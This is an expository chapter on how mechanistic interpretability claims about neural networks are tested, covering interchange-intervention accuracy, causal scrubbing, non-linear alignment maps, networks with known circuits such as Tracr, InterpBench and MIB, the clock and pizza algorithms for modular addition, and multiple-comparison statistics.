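Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report the **interchange-intervention accuracy**, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and source are always the same input, this accuracy only measures how often the two agree without any intervention. Only swaps between different inputs provide information beyond that.

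A small network described by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how much the score depends on the alignment. The network takes two numbers, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The proposed program stores p and q separately and then combines them, and the obvious alignment links p to h₁ and q to h₂.

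Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Moving p in the program gives (1, 1), so the program outputs "true". Moving h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This one failure shows that the program is not an exact abstraction of the network under this alignment. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and both variables, the program and the network agree on 30 of 32 swaps, a score of 94%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar network that is right on all four inputs but scores 81.25% (26 of 32).

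But the network does hold p and q separately, along directions that each combine both neurons. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals q. If researchers swap these combinations instead of the individual neurons, the network's output matches the proposed mechanism's after every swap.

Nobody can find such combinations by eye in a large network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore developed *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights and the program's rules fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations that makes the network match the program as often as possible. The disputed search for a position signal in GPT-2 small used the same kind of optimisation, so a dormant route can also produce a match in distributed alignment search.

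### A perfect score and a closer look

Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A program that works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results scored 100% at the first layer. When the researchers could link variables only to groups of individual neurons, the best score was 73%. A rival program that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50%, the same as guessing, even with the rotation. That failure makes the 100% score more informative, because it suggests that the search couldn't fit just any program to this network.

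A program that stored only whether the left pair matched also did well, scoring up to 99% in a larger version of the network. The two results are compatible because a network that compares both pairs also compares the left one.

The second test used BERT, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". A program that stored whether the first word implies the second scored 100% at layer 9. Taken alone, this score would suggest that BERT had computed the relation between "taxi" and "car" by that layer and stored the result.

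The researchers then searched inside the part of BERT's activations that they had linked to this variable, and found smaller parts that carried the identities of the individual words, with scores of 97 to 98%. The larger part therefore stored the two words rather than a relation between them. The same check on the network that compares objects scored only about 50%, which supports the claim that this network stores the result of the comparison and no longer stores the objects. In the addition example, researchers could look for a smaller part of the group that carries the first number alone. They won't find one if the group stores only a sum.

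### Scores below 100%

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a lower score measures how closely the program approximates the network, and an approximation can still be enough for a real explanation. Pîslar and colleagues are more doubtful, and ask whether a program is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed.

The answer depends partly on how often a wrong program would agree by luck. Suppose the output is "true" or "false", equally often, and the program describes the network on a fraction f of the swaps and agrees by chance on half of the rest. The score is then f + (1 − f)/2, so a score of 70% means that f is only 40%. Agreeing by chance is even easier when one answer is more common than the other. In the network with p and q, only 4 of the 16 swaps of either variable should give "true", so a network that always answered "false" would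 score 75%, which makes the 94% less impressive. The score also depends on which swaps researchers include. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a different mix of swaps as a different claim, with its own confidence bounds.

Pîslar and colleagues propose using different programs to describe the network on different inputs. They measure the *strength* of such a combination by the share of inputs assigned to a program that describes intermediate steps. Assigning every input to the trivial model, which describes none, gives a perfect score but zero strength. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 short logical expressions and looked for programs that matched it without failure. Individual programs covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

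The researchers assigned inputs to programs by looking at which swaps had succeeded, so part of this gain comes from selection. A rule, set in advance, for which inputs go with which program, such as one for expressions that begin with "not", would be better evidence that the network switches between methods.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable, and the program predicts a new output. In **causal scrubbing**, researchers change what the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and check that the output stays the same. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, presented the method in 2022. The method assumes that any hypothesis about a network implies which activations researchers can resample without affecting its behaviour.

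Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons holds only the sum of the first two numbers. On the input (2, 5, 4), researchers can replace the group's activations with those from (3, 4, 9). If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 11, because the first two numbers add up to 7 in both inputs. If a part of the network doesn't appear in the hypothesis, they can insert its activations from any input. In the task with Mary and John, someone might claim that a certain head signals only whether the repeated name came first or second. Researchers would then replace the head's activations with those from a random sentence with the same order, whatever its names and objects. They make these replacements throughout the network at once, working backwards from the output, so that each part receives information that matches the original only in the ways that matter under the hypothesis.

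They usually score the result by how much of the network's performance survives. If the loss measures the error of its predictions, then

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss),

where the random loss is the error when the outputs no longer have anything to do with the inputs. If the original loss is 2, the random loss 6 and the scrubbed loss 3, the hypothesis recovers 3/4, or 75%.

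A preserved score supports the claim that the network doesn't need the distinctions the hypothesis ignores, but it is not evidence that the network uses everything the hypothesis includes. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits no resampling, so it scores 100%. Adding an unnecessary variable to a good hypothesis doesn't lower the expected score either, because it only narrows the choice of replacements. Interchange interventions can detect an unnecessary variable, because if the network doesn't use it, swapping it leaves the output unchanged where the program predicts a change.

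Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average loss. Suppose a hypothesis omits two heads. On half of the prompts, resampling them removes a helpful contribution and raises the loss from 2 to 3. On the other half, it removes a harmful one and lowers the loss from 2 to 1. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss although it is wrong about every prompt. Such cancellation could occur in GPT-2 small, because its negative name movers counteract the heads that support the right name. Researchers can check for cancellation by comparing the losses prompt by prompt and by resampling each omitted part separately.

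Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. In both cases it aimed to refine an earlier account of the mechanism, which is probably the best use of the method. When resampling one part lowers the score, researchers can see where the account leaves something out.

### Simulating a neuron from a description

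The hypothesis can also be a phrase in ordinary language, such as "active on words about baseball". In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test such phrases automatically. GPT-4 first wrote a short description of a neuron based on passages marked with the neuron's activations. Then, given only the description and a text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match up to scale and 0 for no relationship.

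Suppose a neuron's real activations on four words are 0, 0, 8 and 1, and the simulation predicts 0, 2, 10 and 0. The simulation misses the weak activation on the last word and predicts one on the second word that did not occur. The correlation is still 0.96, because the strong activation on the third word dominates the score. A description can therefore score well even if it covers only a neuron's strongest examples.

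The OpenAI group described all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. The scores may be low because the descriptions were bad, because GPT-4 simulated good descriptions badly, or because the neurons don't respond to anything that fits in a short phrase.

Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested the highest-confidence descriptions more strictly. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts its description covered, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even these descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. A good simulation shows when a neuron is active but, like a probe, doesn't show what the network does with the activation.

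Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a similar test on tools that read activations in current models. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. AI agents had to predict the results of these edits. Agents with the activation-reading tools did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools may still have described the activations correctly, but the descriptions didn't help the agents predict what the model would do.

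### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In most studies, researchers test one or a few programs and don't know how many others would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could count the programs that passed. The simplest network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

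They first listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone and kept the 85 that made no errors. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates agreed with the activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Several interpretations can fit even a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if researchers count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if they count only activations above 1.5. Each choice leads to further choices in the next layer, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies. Arguably, this neuron just counts the ones. The search allowed only two values per variable, so it couldn't find that interpretation, and some of the 45,543 it did find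 may be partial versions of a fuller description.

Méloux and colleagues also started from programs and looked for matches in the network. Many programs compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both results are true. Another checks whether only A is 1, checks whether only B is 1, and accepts either. The researchers tested two programs, searching for groups of neurons that matched the programs' variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They found perfect alignments for both programs, 159 in total.

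The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

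These counts may be too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits in the larger experiments, but the counting was otherwise generous. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding an idle connection to a circuit makes a new one. Méloux and colleagues also count the same program in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network with a backup would produce such a pair without any conflict. Two different programs with perfect scores in one network are harder to dismiss.

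### Maps that can fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reach a more general result by looking at the map between activations and variables. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, any program that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

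- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the program's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most. If each input leaves a unique trace in the activations, a sufficiently complicated map can encode which inputs went into a swap. The map can then act as a kind of lookup table for every possible swap, converting the swapped variables into whatever activations make the network give the program's answer. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 8), one map would make the addition network output 13, as program A predicts, and another would make it output 15, as program B predicts.

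Training may not find such a map even though one provably exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could, using small reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had worked well at the first layer and badly at the third. The more flexible maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on the type of map. The flexible maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. Training failed for the program that stores the first object's identity, where scores stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were still too small.

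They then tested indirect objects, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their program stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. They compared it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learn the task, but with a flexible map they could align the program with all of them. The alignment score was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

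That result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. It suggests that the map itself was computing the program's answers. An eight-layer map is itself a neural network, and the researchers train it to produce those answers. If the model under study only has to pass on enough information about the input, a perfect score is evidence about the map.

### Three replies

One response is to restrict the map. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model could do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The linear map therefore seems to be the better test. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's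 accuracy, so the map itself may contribute to the score. Other studies have found that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between power and trustworthiness and never resolved it.

Researchers can also require the alignment to work on inputs of a new kind. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low, apparently because the map had memorised facts about particular names. This test is easy to run, and it would have shown that the perfect scores on random models depended on test sentences that reused names from training. It can't help with XOR, which has only four inputs apart from noise, all of which appear in training. This limits what researchers can conclude about language models from the XOR counts. A task with more inputs gives researchers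 more chances to distinguish rival programs, provided they look for inputs on which the programs differ.

The last response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Researchers may likewise have no practical reason to choose between two accounts of a network that let them predict and control it equally well. But the comparison holds only if the accounts agree for every use researchers have in mind. Two programs that match the network on the tested swaps may still point to different neurons as the ones to change to disable the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest account would solve the problem, since two quite different accounts may differ in size by a single neuron. They suggest that researchers give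 a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out and test the explanation against several criteria at once.

### What follows from a match, a mismatch or several matches

A match is stronger evidence for a mechanism than a probe or an ablation result, because the program specifies in advance how the output should change. Its strength depends on how easily a wrong program would have matched. If the same type of map also gives 100% on a network with random weights, the result is about as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so it barely supports the claim. The 100% for the network that compares pairs of objects is stronger evidence, since the same search failed with a rival program. Even then, the conclusion covers only the program's variables, at the places and on the kinds of input that the researchers tested.

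A mismatch is evidence that the program, the alignment, or both are wrong. In the network with p and q, the program was right and the alignment was wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss structure that is there. To argue that a network lacks a variable, researchers have to search widely for an alignment, and if they tried only linear maps, they have to limit the negative result to linear maps.

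When several programs match, researchers should first check whether they conflict, since one may be part of another. If they do conflict, researchers should look for a swap for which the programs predict different outputs. Until they find one, the evidence supports what the programs have in common. For example, if the network outputs 13 after the swap with (4, 5, 7), two of the three ways to pair the numbers remain possible. Both include the third number in the stored sum, and a swap with (4, 6, 8) would show which other number is added to it.

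## Networks whose mechanism is known or can be fully worked out

To find out how often a method errs, researchers have to test it on models where they already know the right answer. The flexible maps lost credibility when they scored 100% on models with random weights, because researchers knew those models had no mechanism for choosing between two names. On an ordinary trained model, nobody could have told a false match from a true one.

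Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 connections carry out a task, and a method selects 40 connections, including 16 of those 20. It has missed 4 and wrongly selected 24. Researchers can count these errors only if they know which 20 connections carry out the task. Otherwise, they can check whether the selected connections reproduce the network's output, but the connections may well do so despite the errors. Agreement with a second method doesn't prove the selection correct either, since both methods may make the same mistakes.

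### A microprocessor as the test subject

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a chip that engineers understand completely, to see how much of the engineers' explanation the methods would recover. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which has 3,510 transistors. The three "behaviours" they studied were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers explain the chip as repeating a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a circuit that adds two stored numbers. That circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

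"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games because they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that those games happened to need while starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The removals showed which transistors each game needed, but they were a poor guide to what each transistor does, just as ablating an attention head doesn't reveal the head's role.

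Other methods gave a similar mixture of true and misleading results. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing, which are real features of the chip but explain little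 about how it computes.

Jonas and Kording raise most of the objections to their analogy themselves. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and are products of evolution, so a method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any manipulation. They concede more to the objection that starting a game uses many functions at once, and that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to isolating one operation, for example by patching between two sentences that differ in one name. The chip study is therefore a better argument against removing parts during a broad task than against carefully matched patching.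 *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on gene activity in single cells, accepts Jonas and Kording's argument and suggests that biologists who study gene regulation are in a similar position.

Another limit of the study is that Jonas and Kording judged whether the results amounted to a satisfying understanding, but did not count how many connections each method got right. To measure an error rate, researchers need a network for which they have a list of the correct parts.

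### Compiling a program into a network

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write its weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the paper's programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the text "x a c x", an MLP first marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions, so researchers know where every quantity is.

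Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while penalising changes to each layer's output. The fraction program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original ones (average cosine similarity of about 0.8). The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this restricted training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

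### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers, each trained to follow a given circuit. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, the researchers made interchange interventions in both the program and the network, and adjusted the network's weights until both gave the same answers.

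That alone does not stop the rest of the network from taking part in the computation. Suppose the program outputs 3x + 2. The network could have one component that contributes 3x and two others that contribute x + 1 and 1 − x. Swapping the first component always gives the answer that the program predicts, because the other two sum to 2. But swapping only the second component changes the output, although it is supposed to be irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues also swapped components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until each passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

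A network trained to contain a known circuit resembles a normally trained network more than a compiled one. For one task, the spread of its weights was much closer to that of a normally trained network (a divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network). However, the known answer holds only for the kind of intervention used in training. Replacing single components outside the circuit with their means had almost no effect, but replacing them with zero (zero ablation) sometimes changed many outputs. In one network, half of these components each changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The components could be supplying constants, which zero ablation removes and replacement with the mean preserves.

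### How well circuit-finding methods do

Researchers often score a method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. A method with a good AUROC can still select many false connections, because they usually far outnumber true ones. For example, a method that selects 80% of the true connections and 20% of the false ones, with no ranking within the selected or unselected group, has an AUROC of 0.8. In the network with 1,000 connections, 20 of them true, it would select 16 true connections and 196 false ones.

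Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. The best overall was ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Plain attribution patching did worst. If one result were drawn at random from each of these two methods, ACDC's would have about a 91% chance of being higher. A version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not clearly separated ACDC from another method that it outperformed here, so knowing the correct circuits in advance made a practical difference.

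Circuits found by hand are a doubtful standard. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. Gupta and colleagues found support for this in GPT-2 small, where some components outside the published indirect-object circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

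Error rates also depend on how researchers use a method. On two compiled programs, ACDC did badly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from another input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros. Zero is probably a natural "off" value in networks whose weights and activations are mostly zero. In the InterpBench networks, however, zero ablation was the replacement that pointed to components outside the circuit. So even perfect recovery of a known circuit doesn't show that the same replacement value will work in other networks.

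### What the MIB benchmark adds

*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that compares methods on larger models. Its circuit track covers the search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuit for any of these models and tasks. In this track, the true circuit is known only for one additional network, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain an indirect-object circuit, following InterpBench.

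On the four ordinary models, they score how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. If f(k) is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit with a fraction k of the connections recovers, relative to a circuit with no connections, then

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. Some of the results on indirect objects were:

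| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
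| Matching one component's output to the next one's input, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Direct activation patching gave the circuits closest to GPT-2's behaviour but was the worst method at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Neither explains why reversing its ranking would have scored 0.72. The known-circuit column comes from a single network, and random rankings averaged 0.44 on it, so small differences mean little. But the two columns differ enough that we can't assume a faithful circuit contains the right connections.

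MIB's second track is about finding where a model stores a variable. For 17 + 25, the variable might be the carried 1. Researchers replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. A program that adds column by column would then output 32 instead of 42, and the researchers check whether the model does too. Another task in this track covers the country, continent and language of cities. Here the program is the researchers' hypothesis, so a high score has the same weaknesses as any interchange-intervention accuracy.

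*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Several of the submitted circuit methods matched or beat earlier ones on real models. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the data. The second team's method did very well on most tasks but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for an older method. None of the submissions has a reported score on the network with the known circuit, so it is unknown whether the gains in faithfulness came with fewer wrong connections. In the variable track, non-linear maps brought large improvements, but these are hard to interpret because such maps have also fitted models with random weights.

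### Addition on a clock

Some networks are small enough for researchers to work out the mechanism after ordinary training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could run it on all of them.

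They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. A clock with 12 hours shows how this works. Each number a becomes a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 30°. The network then combines the two points with the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For 8 + 7, the angles are 240° and 210°. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 is 3 on a clock. The network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate c with cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer.

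The neighbouring candidates, 2 and 4, score 0.87, only 0.13 less than the right answer. A second frequency widens the gap. If each hour also counts as 150°, the two neighbours score −0.87 on that circle, for a total of 0. The right answer totals 2, and the best wrong answers total 1. With 113 numbers, the gap on a single low-frequency circle would be far smaller. The network used five frequencies.

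Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence:

- The weights and activations varied periodically with the input numbers, mostly at a few frequencies.
- The weights that turn MLP activations into logits were close to a sum of sines and cosines at those frequencies.
- The attention heads and most MLP neurons closely followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, as the identities require.
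- Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Ablation supports the claim that the network uses these frequencies, and the weights and neurons support a claim about how it combines them, so the full explanation needs both kinds of evidence.

### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that other networks trained on modular addition use a different method. They call this method Pizza and use Clock for the one based on the identities. In Pizza, the network averages the two points and works from their midpoint. For 8 + 7, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock again.

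Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The points for 11 and 4 are 210° apart, so their midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre of the circle, compared with 0.97 for 8 and 7. Both pairs sum to 3, but Pizza gives a much weaker signal for 11 + 4. If two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 8 and 2, their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. That can't happen with 113 numbers, because 113 is odd. Some pairs are still nearly opposite at one frequency, but they usually aren't at another.

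Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. The logit of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. A second test used gradients. Pizza depends only on the sum of the two points, so nudging either point in a given direction has the same effect, unlike in Clock. Networks with ordinary attention mostly behaved like Clock, while networks whose attention they had fixed to weigh both numbers equally behaved like Pizza. Some networks ran several versions in parallel, and others did something more complicated.

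The input vectors for numbers form circles in both Clock and Pizza networks, so this periodic structure, the most striking evidence for Clock, can't distinguish the two. The result shows that a different network can learn the same task without using Clock, but it doesn't overturn the analysis of the original network. Clock and Pizza make different predictions about measurable quantities, unlike many of the rival explanations that researchers have counted for XOR networks.

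### Two accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, in which "multiplying" two shuffles means doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to multiply shuffles and proposed that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, then multiply two matrices to get the matrix of the combined shuffle. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and proposed instead that it sorts shuffles into classes called cosets. One such class contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to fifth place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the card in third place to fifth, the combined shuffle must be in that class.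 Three more facts of this kind narrow the 24 possibilities to one.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for a better system of checking results. The two papers in dispute had passed peer review and seemed credible, yet they reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, showed that both were partly right and that their experiments had not been directly comparable.

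Evidence from the same network could support both the matrix account and the coset account. For example, a shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 wherever a card moves from one given place to another, and zeros elsewhere. A candidate answer's score is the sum of the diagonal after the matrix of the combined shuffle is multiplied by the inverse of the candidate's matrix. This score is the number of cards that the candidate sends to the right place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. But the shuffles that send a given card to a given place also form a coset, so the score can be described in terms of cosets too. Evidence that activations follow the matrices will therefore often fit the coset account as well, and researchers need a test on which the two accounts differ.

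Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete account, in which the network uses the matrices only through a small set of vectors that the shuffles rearrange among themselves. They tested it by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. For shuffles of five objects, the proof ran about three times faster than checking every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get useful guarantees from either earlier account alone, which is good evidence that the new account captures something the others missed.

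### From small networks to large ones

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and some are artificial. Gupta and colleagues note that each of their networks performs a single algorithm, while a language model handles many tasks at once. A method could do well on such a network and fail when thousands of mechanisms share the same neurons. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

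The usual reply is that failing an easy test is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in their networks won't find one in a leading language model either. Jonas and Kording make the same argument about processors and brains. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who wants to keep using the method, because its results on large models can't be checked directly and it failed the one available check.

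But the argument assumes that the small network is easier in every relevant way, which isn't always true. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test, and this could explain why plain attribution patching did so badly. A large model may not have that problem. Researchers can check this defence by measuring the large model's gradients and by comparing a sample of the estimates with direct patching. Comparisons with direct patching have already revealed large errors on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, so attribution patching needs rechecking there even if its failure on the small networks was an artefact.

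## Random controls, samples of inputs and replication

Repeating an ablation on a neural network with the same weights and inputs gives the same result. Researchers still need statistics because their conclusions go beyond the runs they made. Those conclusions can change with the inputs they sampled, the training run that produced the network, the choices they made in the analysis, and the number of components they searched.

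Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between prompts. With 20 prompts, the standard error is 1.5/√20, or 0.34, so another sample could easily have given an average of 0 or 0.6. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.03. Samples as small as 20 occur in practice. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small using 20 pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

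Testing one network on more prompts does not show whether other networks work the same way. Ten thousand prompts may establish what GPT-2 small does, but a claim about how transformers in general learn to identify indirect objects would still rest on a sample of one network.

The analyst's choices add further variation. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into a faithfulness score. Just two options for each would give 64 ways to score the same circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a brain-imaging study in which research groups got different results from the same data and research question.

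### Searching many components at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive for 5% of the components that don't matter. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads mattered, researchers who tested them all would still expect about 7 (0.05 × 144) to look important. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or over 99.9%. The expected number of false positives would be about 515 for the 10,296 pairs of heads and about 1,600 for the network's roughly 32,000 connections.

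*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places tested, so it found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotions in the photographs.

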